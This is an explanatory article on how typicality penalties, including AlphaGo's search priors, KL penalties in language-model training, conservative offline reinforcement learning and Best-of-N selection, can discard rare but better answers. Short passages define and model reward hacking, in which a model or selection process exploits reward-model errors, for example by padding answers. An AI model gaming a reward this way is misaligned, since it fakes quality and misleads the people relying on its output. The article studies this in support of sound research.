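# The cost of typicality penalties to rare but superior answers

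## What a typicality penalty is and what it can cost

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo therefore concentrated its search on moves that a strong human might play.

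Two moves from the match became famous because almost no human would have played them. AlphaGo played one, move 37 of game two. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee played the other, move 78 of game four, a wedge in the centre of the board. He had lost the first three games, and commentators thought he was losing the fourth. AlphaGo replied with an error and eventually resigned. Google put the chance of a human playing each move at 1 in 10,000.

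A typicality penalty is any rule that makes a system less likely to produce, choose or approve an answer because the answer is unlike some reference body of answers. AlphaGo's preference for plausible moves is one example. Such rules are common in AI and usually useful, since most moves that no expert would play are bad. But they can also discard an unfamiliar answer that is better than the familiar ones. How often that happens, and how much worse the chosen answer is, depends on details that the two Go moves help illustrate.

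### How a search can overrule a prior, or starve a good move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, described the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five months before the Seoul match. It used two kinds of neural network. A policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between human players, and on unseen positions it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The probability it gives to a move is that move's prior. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. The program then simulated many continuations, and at each position in a simulation it followed the move *a* with the highest total of

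Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, P(a) is the move's prior, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When the simulations ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most.

The second term is a bonus for moves that look human and that the search has not yet tried much. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so after many visits a move's selection depends mainly on its results. If simulations through a move with a low prior keep ending well, its high Q makes up for its small bonus, and the move can receive the most visits.

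A move with a low prior may have difficulty getting its first few visits. The bonus for an untried move is c · P · √N. Suppose c is 1 and the move's estimated value starts 0.1 below that of the current favourite, whose own bonus has become negligible. The move is then tried after one simulation if its prior is 0.1, but only after a million if its prior is 0.0001. A prior a thousand times smaller makes the delay a million times longer because the bonus grows only with the square root of N. Deep in the tree, where each position receives a small share of the simulations, a move with such a low prior may never be tried.

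*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced the Go program KataGo, describes another way a search can miss a good but unusual move. KataGo's training adds random noise to the priors so that the search sometimes tries unusual moves. Even when such a move was good, its first evaluation could be negative, and the search then dropped it. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of simulations on any move it has tried, and this minimum grows with the square root of the product of the move's prior and the total number of simulations. The paper also notes that the great majority of moves introduced by noise are bad. So before KataGo trains its policy network on the results, it subtracts the forced simulations, except where the move turned out well. The program does this extra exploration on every position, although it helps in only a few.

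The evidence only partly supports reading Lee's win as a case of starvation. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected something close to it: a tree search neglects lines that look irrelevant, and one of them mattered. A low prior explains why AlphaGo would not have prepared for move 78, but the prior no longer counted once Lee had played the move, and AlphaGo still misjudged the position. Its value network put its winning chances at around 70% at move 79, and the estimate dropped sharply only at move 87, according to posts by Hassabis quoted in WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, offered several possible causes in a talk that June, which a participant summarised in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The answer may have been too deep in the tree,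 or the value network may have been weak because its training set held too few similar positions. Further training fixed the fault. Move 78 also had an adequate answer: in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a computer review of the game, KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after it. Lee's move was superior against the opponent he faced, but how much of AlphaGo's loss was due to the low prior remains a matter of inference.

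One result in the original AlphaGo paper is relevant to choosing a reference. Silver and colleagues trained a second policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. It beat the human-imitating network in more than 80% of games but was a worse source of priors for the search. They presumed this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) concentrates on the single best one. A search guided by a narrower prior has fewer chances to correct errors in that prior.

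### Three senses of "rare"

An answer can be "rare" in three senses: improbable for the model, which would seldom produce it unprompted; unfamiliar to the evaluator, which has judged few answers like it; or unexpected by experts. Move 37 was improbable under AlphaGo's policy network and surprised the commentators, yet AlphaGo evaluated it well enough to choose it. Move 78 was just as improbable, and professionals had not foreseen it either. AlphaGo misjudged the positions that followed, which were also unfamiliar to its evaluator if Huang's suggestion about the training set is right.

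More sampling helps when an answer is improbable for the model, but not when an evaluator misjudges the answer. Experts' surprise is weaker evidence than either low model probability or evaluator error, because a model may easily find answers that specialists never thought to try.

A system measures typicality against a set of probabilities called its reference distribution. These come from a body of data or from a base model, which for a chatbot is usually the language model before reinforcement learning. Coverage is the total probability that the reference distribution gives to good answers. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct proof on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one is correct is about 0.1% after a thousand attempts and about 63% after a million. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. It is useful because it measures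 what a model can produce separately from what a selection rule picks out.

When the true quality of an answer is hard or impossible to observe, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good an answer is, often from examples of human ratings. Its predictions are least reliable on out-of-distribution answers, meaning those unlike the answers in its training data. A system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the answers the reward model overrates. Exploiting scoring errors to get a high score, instead of giving good answers, is called reward hacking. For instance, if raters favoured long answers, a model could raise its score by padding.

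One defence, pessimism, ranks options by a low estimate of their value, usually a lower confidence bound, and deducts more where there is less evidence. An unfamiliar answer then needs a higher predicted value to win. A checker removes much of the need for pessimism because it tests correctness directly, regardless of how familiar the answer looks. For example, a proof assistant verifies each step of a formal proof, and a test suite runs a program and compares its outputs with the correct ones.

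### Producing, scoring and approving

A typicality penalty can act at three points between a question and an accepted answer. The earliest is when answers are produced. AlphaGo's prior acts at this point, as does the KL penalty used in training language models, which grows as the model drifts from its reference distribution. A good answer lost at this point never appears in the output, so a researcher can measure the loss only by changing the penalty and comparing the results.

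A typicality penalty can also apply when answers are scored. In Best-of-N, a system draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest, so a deduction for unfamiliarity can change which answer it keeps. The loss is easier to measure here because the discarded answer is still in the pool. If pass@N (the share of problems for which at least one of the N answers is correct) is high but the selected answers are often wrong, the selection rule is discarding correct ones.

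The last step is approval, where a person or another AI model decides whether to accept the system's answer. A reviewer who rejects any answer that looks strange imposes a typicality penalty, even if no formula contains one. The loss from such rejections is hard to measure, because showing that a rejected answer was right usually requires solving the problem another way.

### What a KL penalty does to a rare answer

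The KL penalty is the best understood of these rules, because its effect has an exact formula. Write p₀(y) for the reference probability of an answer y, p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) for its reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

The divergence between the model and the reference is zero when they are identical, and it grows as the model shifts probability towards answers that the reference seldom gives. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

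If we define p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the objective becomes β · log Z − β · KL(p‖p\*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p\*. So at the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) derives the same result by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, with β setting how far the evidence can move the belief. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work on control theory in the 2000s.

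Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and reference probability 0.000001, and a wrong answer has reward 0 and reference probability 0.1. The wrong answer starts out 100,000 times more likely. The reward multiplies the correct answer's weight by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong answer's weight unchanged.

| β | Multiplier for the correct answer | Result at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 148 | wrong answer about 670 times likelier |
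| 0.1 | about 22,000 | wrong answer about 4.5 times likelier |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | correct answer about 4,900 times likelier |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 reverses the outcome, and the change occurs near 0.087. The rare answer comes out ahead when its reward advantage exceeds β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two reference probabilities. That logarithm is about 11.5 here, so at β = 0.1 the correct answer would need an advantage of 1.15, but it has only 1.

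*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when every answer earns either 0 or 1, the penalised optimum raises the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly 1/β. It also considers swapping the two distributions in the divergence. The usual direction penalises the model for giving answers that the reference rarely gives, while the opposite direction, KL(p₀‖p), penalises it for abandoning answers that the reference often gives. The difference is very large for rare answers. If the one-in-a-million answer is the only correct one and β is 0.1, the formulas give it a probability of about 2% under the usual penalty and about 90% under the other.

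AlphaGo's search follows the more forgiving direction. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues (2020) proved that the share of visits each move receives in this family of programs approximates the distribution that maximises estimated value minus this kind of penalty for departing from the prior. The weight on the penalty falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulations. A move with a tiny prior and a known high value can therefore take most of the visits, as move 37 did. However, the theorem cannot supply the value of a move that the search has never tried. Grill and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, since some moves would need a very large number of simulations to receive even one visit.

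With language models, making β small is the obvious response to the table, and it helps a rare correct answer compete with common wrong ones but not with common correct ones. If two proofs both earn reward 1, exp(1/β) multiplies their probabilities equally, so if one was 100,000 times as likely as the other under the reference model, it still is after training. The rarer proof may be shorter or more illuminating, but a reward based only on correctness does not favour it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, argues more broadly that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum itself tends to show mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would be acceptable.

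*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimum never gives zero probability to an answer the reference allows. This is compatible with the previous result because the two use "mode collapse" differently. An answer with a probability of one in a billion still has a nonzero probability, but it is very unlikely to appear in a few hundred samples. In practice, training may also not reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a very small β pushes it towards whatever raises its rate of valid answers, which is most easily done by repeating a handful of them. Weakening a typicality penalty can therefore leave a model with less variety than the reference had.

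Experiments have shown some of this cost. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model with KL penalties of six strengths and compared them with replay, a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On a mathematics task called MathIR, pass@8 was 0.207 with the strongest penalty (β = 0.3) and 0.816 with replay. On a planning task called PantryPlan, the same penalty scored slightly higher than replay, 0.825 against 0.797, and preserved far more diversity. One possible reason for the different results is that, by the formula, the optimum at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only about 28. That is plenty for a task the model can already solve some of the time, but very little for one it almost never solves. However, the comparison is with another method, so the whole gap on MathIR should not be attributed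 to the penalty.

The penalty's benefits are also open to question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that an explicit KL penalty lets a model gain more of the measured reward for the same distance from the reference, but no more of the true reward. It adds that, in practice, the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

### When it is right to discard unfamiliar answers

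The worked example assumed that the reward was accurate, but reward models make mistakes. At β = 0.05, a nonsensical answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 1 gets the same 485-million-fold lift as a correct answer with that score. Changing β can't separate the two, because it changes both lifts equally. Whether to trust unfamiliar answers that score well depends on how many of them are right and on what further test is available.

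Suppose 5% of high-scoring unfamiliar answers are correct, and the best familiar answer is correct 60% of the time. With no other information, anyone who wants a correct answer should take the familiar one. The typicality penalty discards some good answers here, but it is still the better policy.

If we now add a check that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 unfamiliar answers, 45 of the 50 correct ones pass, and so do 190 of the 950 wrong ones. An unfamiliar answer that passes is therefore correct about 19% of the time (45 out of 235), and the familiar answer is still the better bet. If the check passes only 0.1% of wrong answers, about one wrong answer passes along with the 45 correct ones, so an answer that passes is correct about 98% of the time. Discarding it for being unfamiliar would then be a serious mistake. The unfamiliar answer becomes the better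 bet once the check passes fewer than about 3% of wrong answers. The share of correct answers that pass matters much less. If the check passed 0.1% of wrong answers and only half of the correct ones, an answer that passed would still be correct about 96% of the time.

The comparison changes if we apply the same check to the familiar answer. If it passes, its chance of being correct rises well above 60%, and there is little reason to look further. If it fails even the loose check, its chance falls to about 16%, slightly below the 19% of an unfamiliar answer that passed, so a fairly poor check can justify choosing the unfamiliar answer.

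These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption that 5% of high-scoring unfamiliar answers are correct. If only one in 10,000 were correct, an answer that passed the strict check would be just 8% likely to be right, and raising that to 60% would require a check that passes no more than about 0.006% of wrong answers. The calculations also assume that the check's errors are independent of the reward model's. A second model trained on much the same data may well make the same mistakes, and if it passes every wrong answer that the reward model overrated, its approval doesn't raise the probability of a correct answer above 5%.

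## Offline reinforcement learning: actions missing from the data

Testing an unfamiliar answer can show that it is good, but offline reinforcement learning does not allow such tests during training. The system learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a robot's logs or a hospital's treatment histories, and cannot try anything new. Developers use this approach where experiments would be slow, expensive or dangerous. If an action seldom or never appears in the record, the system must estimate its value from data on other actions and cannot test the estimate. A rare action in this setting is therefore one unfamiliar to the evaluator.

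### Why untried actions look too good

Each entry in the record contains a state s (the situation), an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. From these entries the system learns a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less, shrinking by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Q-learning, a standard method, repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards the target

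r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ possible in the next state. The record supplies r and s′, but the action with the highest estimate may be one that nobody took there.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a network can assign to actions that are missing or rare in the data. They wrote that this error can arise when the data contain nothing similar to an action, or too few examples to show how often each outcome follows it. It can also arise because training weights examples by how common they are in the data, so a network can fit the usual actions well and still be wrong about those that a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would take.

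The network's value estimates for actions missing from the data can be too high or too low, but the system picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one that is overestimated. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.6 and the network estimates it correctly. Twenty untried actions are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. At least one of the twenty will almost certainly be estimated at 0.8, and the system will choose it over the better, familiar action.

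Bootstrapping, or building one estimate on another, then spreads the error. If γ is 0.99 and the best estimate in the next state is 10 too high, the target for the action leading there is 9.9 too high, even if the record contains that action many times. A hundred steps earlier on the same path, the excess is still about 3.7. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this becomes a cycle. A network tends to give similar actions similar values, so when the value of a recorded action rises, the values of similar untried actions rise too, and these feed into the next round of targets.

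Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same growing record. One copy chose the actions that went into the record, and the other, which only learned from it, did much worse in every trial. In another test, they gave the algorithm a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon moved to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. A system that can act corrects its overestimates by trying the actions it overrates, but a system with a fixed record cannot do this.

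Their remedy was a strict typicality rule. A generative model proposes actions like those in the record, and the system can adjust them slightly before picking the one with the highest value. In a simplified setting without chance events, they proved that a version of this rule does at least as well as the behaviour that produced the record. The drawback is that the system cannot choose an action unlike any in the record, however good it is.

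### Conservative Q-Learning, term by term

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left every action available and lowered the values of unfamiliar ones instead. Their method, CQL, became a common baseline for later work. In its main version, training minimises

α · E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, â) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, â) − target)² ]

Here â is the recorded action, the sum Σ runs over all possible actions, and E is an average over the record. The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which pulls the value of each recorded action towards its target. The first term, the logarithm of the sum, is a smooth version of the maximum. Minimising it lowers the values of all actions, especially those with the highest current estimates. The term with the minus sign raises the values of recorded actions. Both terms therefore act on a high-valued action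 that is common in the record, but only the first, which lowers its value, acts on one that is missing. The constant α sets the strength of both terms.

The size of the deduction follows from the formula if Q is a plain table of numbers. Let π(a) be the probability of choosing action a under a policy that favours high values (in proportion to exp Q), and let π₀(a) be the action's share of the record in that state. Setting the derivative to zero gives a value equal to the target minus

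α · ( π(a) / π₀(a) − 1 )

If the policy would take an action half the time and that action also makes up half the record, its value is not reduced. The value falls by 9α if the action makes up 5% of the record and by 99α if it makes up 0.5%. Actions that the policy takes less often than they appear in the record receive a small bonus. The formula has no finite solution for an action that never appears in the record. That action's value would keep falling as long as training continued, unless the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values stopped it.

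Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. They also proved that, with a large enough α, CQL is "gap-expanding", meaning that it exaggerates how much better the recorded behaviour is than the actions the policy would favour. This is useful when the favoured actions only look good because of errors, but it can hide a favoured action that really is better.

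CQL prevented very large overestimates. A common safeguard at the time was to train several networks and use the lowest estimate. On one dataset for the hopping robot, the lower of two estimates was about 26 trillion above the true return, and the lowest of twenty was still 885,000 above it. CQL's estimate was about 7 below it. Kumar and colleagues also compared CQL with two methods that had no such penalty on five Atari games. With 1% of the available data, CQL scored highest on all five, including 14,012 on Qbert against 384 for the better of the other two methods. With 10% of the data, it won on three games and lost on Seaquest and Asterix. That would make sense if the penalty matters less with more data, although five games is a small sample.

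### How a better action loses

A simpler rule makes it easy to calculate how much a penalty disadvantages rare actions. It scores each action by its average recorded return minus 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears. The penalty has this form because the random error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kumar and colleagues used an error bound of the same form in their analysis, and other researchers have applied the idea to language models by penalizing unfamiliar responses.

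Suppose a rule scores each action by its average reward minus 1/√n, where n is the number of trials in the data, and picks the action with the highest score. A familiar action that has averaged 0.6 over 900 trials has 1/30 deducted and scores 0.567. A better action has averaged 0.95, which is also its true value. It scores 0.45 after four trials, 0.542 after six and 0.572 after seven. The rule therefore picks the worse action until the better one has seven trials, and each such choice loses 0.35 in reward.

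Whether seven trials is too many depends on how often a rare action with a good record really is good. Suppose there are 100 seldom-tried actions, one of which succeeds 95% of the time while the other 99 succeed half the time. If an action has succeeded in all of its first five trials, the chance that it is the good one is only 20%, and its expected success rate is 59%, just below the familiar action's 60%. After six successes out of six, its expected rate is about 64%. The 1/√n rule also switches to the rare action at six, so in this case the deduction is about right. But if ten of the 100 actions were good, two successes out of two would be enough to justify choosing a rare action, and the rule would still require six.

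An action with four trials needs only three more to overcome the penalty, but someone must choose it despite its low score, because a system that always follows the rule will keep taking the familiar action. Systems that can experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty, much as AlphaGo's search added one for moves it had seldom visited. With a bonus of 1/√n, the system would try the better action, which would score 1.45 after four trials, against 0.633 for the familiar one. A system limited to a fixed dataset cannot run new trials, so an action recorded four times stays at four.

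CQL's deduction also differs from 1/√n because it depends on the action's share of the record, not on the number of trials. If α stays the same, an action that makes up 0.5% of the record loses as much after 5,000 trials as after five. Kumar and colleagues note that a smaller α is enough when there are more data. A developer who does not reduce α as the data grow penalises an action for being uncommon even when there is plenty of evidence about it.

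### Does a milder penalty find better actions?

Several later methods respond to the criticism that CQL is too conservative. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reduces the deduction. Its method trains the value of an untried action towards a figure just below the value of the best action in the record. In practice, it estimates that figure by drawing ten actions from a model of the record and taking the highest value among them.

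*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) penalises only actions far from those in the data, because neural networks are often accurate between and near their training examples but poor far away from them. To measure distance, it trains a second network to reconstruct recorded actions and treats an action as far away if the reconstruction error is larger than average.

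Mao and colleagues let the policy choose actions close to recorded ones and limited how far errors spread. Their target for the next state is a weighted average of two maxima, one over recorded actions (weight 1 − λ) and one that also includes nearby actions (weight λ). An error at an untried action is then multiplied by λγ, rather than γ, at each step back. With λ at 0.25 and γ at 0.99, less than 0.1% of the error remains after five steps, compared with 95% in ordinary Q-learning.

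All three papers used D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In its MuJoCo tasks, simulated robots must run or hop. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze by combining parts of different recorded runs, because no single run covers the whole route. The table gives average scores, with each paper's own figures for CQL.

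| Paper | MuJoCo, milder method | MuJoCo, CQL | AntMaze, milder method | AntMaze, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 79.2 | 67.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Shimizu and colleagues | 80.3 | 70.4 | 79.2 | 50.6 |
| Mao and colleagues | 78.9 | 67.3 | 73.2 | 36.3 |

The gains of 10 to 12 points on MuJoCo are less secure than their apparent consistency suggests. Shimizu and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores of Lyu and colleagues' method. When they ran its official code, the method averaged 70.0, no better than CQL. CQL's AntMaze average differs by 14 points between the two papers that report it. On AntMaze, Shimizu and colleagues also added a term that pulls the policy towards recorded actions, which is another typicality penalty, so the gain there does not come from leniency alone.

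Staying close to the recorded actions hurts performance most when the recorded behaviour is poor. Mao and colleagues took two existing methods that never evaluate an action outside the data and added their mild allowance for nearby actions. Over nine MuJoCo datasets, the average score rose from 80.6 to 88.1 for one method and from 83.1 to 89.4 for the other. Most of the improvement came on datasets of middling quality. On the three that included expert behaviour, one method gained slightly and the other lost slightly. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues' method scored 31.8 on data from a hopping robot acting at random, where CQL scored 7.9, but on the three expert datasets the averages were 105 and 100.

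These scores do not measure how often a milder method chose a rare action that was better. In the idealised version of Lyu and colleagues' method, an untried action is never chosen, because its value is always below that of the best recorded one. They explain the gain by arguing that a severe penalty makes the value function drop sharply at the edge of the data, which hinders learning. Part of the loss in performance that seems to come from rejecting rare actions may therefore come from judging familiar ones less accurately.

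Removing the penalty altogether usually makes results much worse. An algorithm with no correction for untried actions averaged 9.0 in Lyu and colleagues' MuJoCo tests. When Shimizu and colleagues set their penalty to zero, results fell on six of seven tasks, in one case from 98.8 to 13.4. Mao and colleagues found that values rose as λ increased and diverged in some runs.

New trials raised scores more than a milder penalty did. Mao and colleagues let the trained systems practise in the AntMaze environments for a million steps. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) is one of the strict methods that evaluate only recorded actions. Its average score rose from 65.4 to 81.7, above the milder method's 73.2 from the fixed data. With the same practice, the milder method reached 92.7. Extra data would help any learner, so not all of the increase is recovery from pessimism.

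### Structure against amount

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, dispute the idea that pessimism should be as mild as possible. They argue that how well a system acts in situations it did not learn from depends on whether the penalties follow the same pattern as the correct solution. For example, if rotating a scene leaves the best action unchanged, it should leave the penalties unchanged too.

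They proved two theorems about very wide neural networks trained to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. The first is that the network will very probably act optimally in the new situations, however large the deductions, as long as the deductions respect the symmetry and the best action stays ahead of the others by a sufficient margin. The second is that in some problems a far more pessimistic set of values that respects the symmetry leads to optimal behaviour in the new situations, while a milder set that violates it does not, even though both work perfectly in training.

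The proof of the second theorem uses an example in which a system starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. The first ends the episode and earns a reward; the other two earn nothing and change nothing. The training positions are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Training applies a deduction to neither useless action at 0°, to one at 90°, to both at 180° and to the other at 270°. The network learns this as a rotating pattern. Although the deductions only lowered values in training, at 45° the pattern overestimates the value of one useless action by about 0.21 times the deduction. If the deduction is large enough, that action looks best, and the system repeats it forever and earns nothing.

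Weltevrede and colleagues then tested networks of ordinary size on Rotational Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle during training and at 100 other angles in the test. The highest possible return is about 1. The table gives mean returns over 50 random seeds.

| Largest deduction | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, new angles | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, new angles |
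|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The two sets of values are identical at 0.01 by construction. Beyond 0.01, larger symmetric deductions improved the results at new angles, while larger asymmetric deductions made them worse.

The symmetric deductions helped because the experimenters decided which action was best before applying them. They first trained a system by ordinary trial and error, treated its preferred action in each state as the best one, and subtracted a constant from every other action, so more pessimism widened the best action's lead. Both theorems similarly assume that the best action still ranks first in training after the deductions. A penalty on unfamiliar actions does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, the action worth 0.95 with four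 trials behind it falls below the one worth 0.6, so the theorems do not apply. Weltevrede and colleagues showed that heavy pessimism need not prevent a system from carrying a good policy over to new situations. They did not test the main complaint against CQL, that heavy pessimism stops the system from finding the better action.

In real offline learning, the pattern of deductions depends on which actions the data contains, so it need not be symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore also trained IQL on ten recorded runs from a single shoulder position, half of them expert and half partly random. The average return at new angles was 0.34. Adding rotated copies of the data raised it to 0.68. Training on the original data alone, but requiring the policy to respond identically to a scene and its rotated copy, raised it to 0.96. To use either remedy, a developer must know the symmetry in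 advance. The evidence comes from one simulated arm and two learning algorithms, IQL and CQL.

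## Best-of-N selection with a penalty on unfamiliar responses

Best-of-N selection shares a weakness with offline reinforcement learning because both rely on learned estimates that the system cannot check. In best-of-N selection, these estimates are a reward model's scores for N answers from a language model.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Suppose a language model answers a maths question correctly 30% of the time. The reward model scores correct answers above nearly all wrong ones, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and scores above everything else. Best-of-N selection succeeds whenever the sampled answers include a correct one and no overrated one.

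| N | Pool contains a correct answer | Pool contains an overrated answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% | 96% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 512 | nearly 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

As N grows, pass@N keeps rising while accuracy collapses. This is reward hacking without any training, since the language model stays the same but a larger pool contains more of the reward model's mistakes. A rule that rejected answers as rare as the overrated one would solve the problem here, but it would also reject a correct answer that was equally rare.

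Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this trade-off mathematically. They describe the reward model by its mean squared error ε², the average squared gap between its score and the true reward over answers from the reference distribution. They then compare a selection method with a better selector that gives each answer y with probability q(y). How hard that selector is to match depends on its coverage coefficient,

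C = Σ q(y)² / p₀(y)

where p₀(y) is again the reference probability. If the better selector always gives the same answer, C is 1 divided by that answer's reference probability, so an answer with a probability of 1/100 has a coefficient of 100. A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, Huang and colleagues proved that Best-of-N falls short of the better selector by at most a constant times

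C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The part divided by N shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better selector's. The square root grows because Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as under the reference distribution. A squared error that averages ε² over answers drawn from that distribution can therefore average up to N · ε² over the selected ones.

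With ε at 0.01 and C at 10, the formula gives 0.56 for N = 100, 0.31 for N = 440 and 1.0 for N = 10,000. The exact values are unreliable because of the unknown constant, but they fall and then rise as N grows, as the error does in experiments. Huang and colleagues also proved that on some problems, even with the best N, the loss shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, whereas a better method can make it shrink in proportion to ε. N is the only setting in best-of-N, so raising it to find better answers also exposes the choice to more scoring errors.

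### The loss that no selection rule can avoid

Some of the loss would remain under any rule. Huang and colleagues proved that for every selection method and any achievable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the method falls short of a selector with a coefficient no higher than C by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

The result covers every method that works only from sampled answers, their reference probabilities and the reward model's scores.

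With a squared error of 0.0001, scores are typically off by 0.01. If the better selector always gives an answer with a reference probability of 1/100, C is 100 and the bound is 0.025. If the answer's probability is 1/10,000, C is 10,000 and the bound is 0.25, a quarter of the reward scale, even though the reward model is equally accurate on average.

Rarity matters this much because errors on rare answers barely affect the average error. An error of size e on an answer with probability p adds only pe² to the mean squared error. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, the score of a 1/100 answer can be off by at most 0.1, but the score of a 1/10,000 answer can be off by 1, the full scale.

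A small example shows why no selection rule can rule out a loss. Suppose the familiar answers are worth 0.5, and the reward model also gives 0.5 to an answer with a probability of 1/10,000. That answer is worth either 0 or 1, and the scores don't show which. Choosing it loses 0.5 if it is worth 0, and rejecting it loses 0.5 if it is worth 1. Deciding by coin toss gives an expected loss of 0.25 in either case, and no rule can guarantee a lower expected loss. A typicality penalty that rejects the answer when it is worth 1 loses 0.5, but much of that loss is due to the missing information.

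Huang and colleagues' proof has a similar structure. They start with a reward model that scores every answer 0. If a method often returns rare answers, they choose true rewards that make those answers bad and a plain sample from the language model better. If the method stays close to the reference distribution, they choose true rewards that make some rare answers good. The reward model's average error is within the same limit in both cases.

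The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a real system loses this much. It does indicate that it would help to have a more accurate reward model, a language model that gives good answers more often, or a checker that tests the rare answer directly.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the bound up to a constant factor. It aims to give each answer the probability

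p(y) = p₀(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − t) / β)

Here r̂(y) is the reward model's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that scores below t has zero probability, and above t its probability rises in proportion to r̂(y) − t. This distribution maximises the expected score minus β times the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The divergence is half the average of (p(y)/p₀(y) − 1)² under the reference distribution.

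The χ² penalty is much harsher on rare answers than the KL penalty. In the earlier example, the only answer that earns a reward starts with a one-in-a-million probability. At β = 0.1, that probability rises to about 2% with the KL penalty, but only to 11 in a million with the χ² penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the χ² rule can never make an answer more than 1/β + 1 times as likely as before. Giving the correct answer a 50% chance under the χ² penalty would require a β of about 0.000002.

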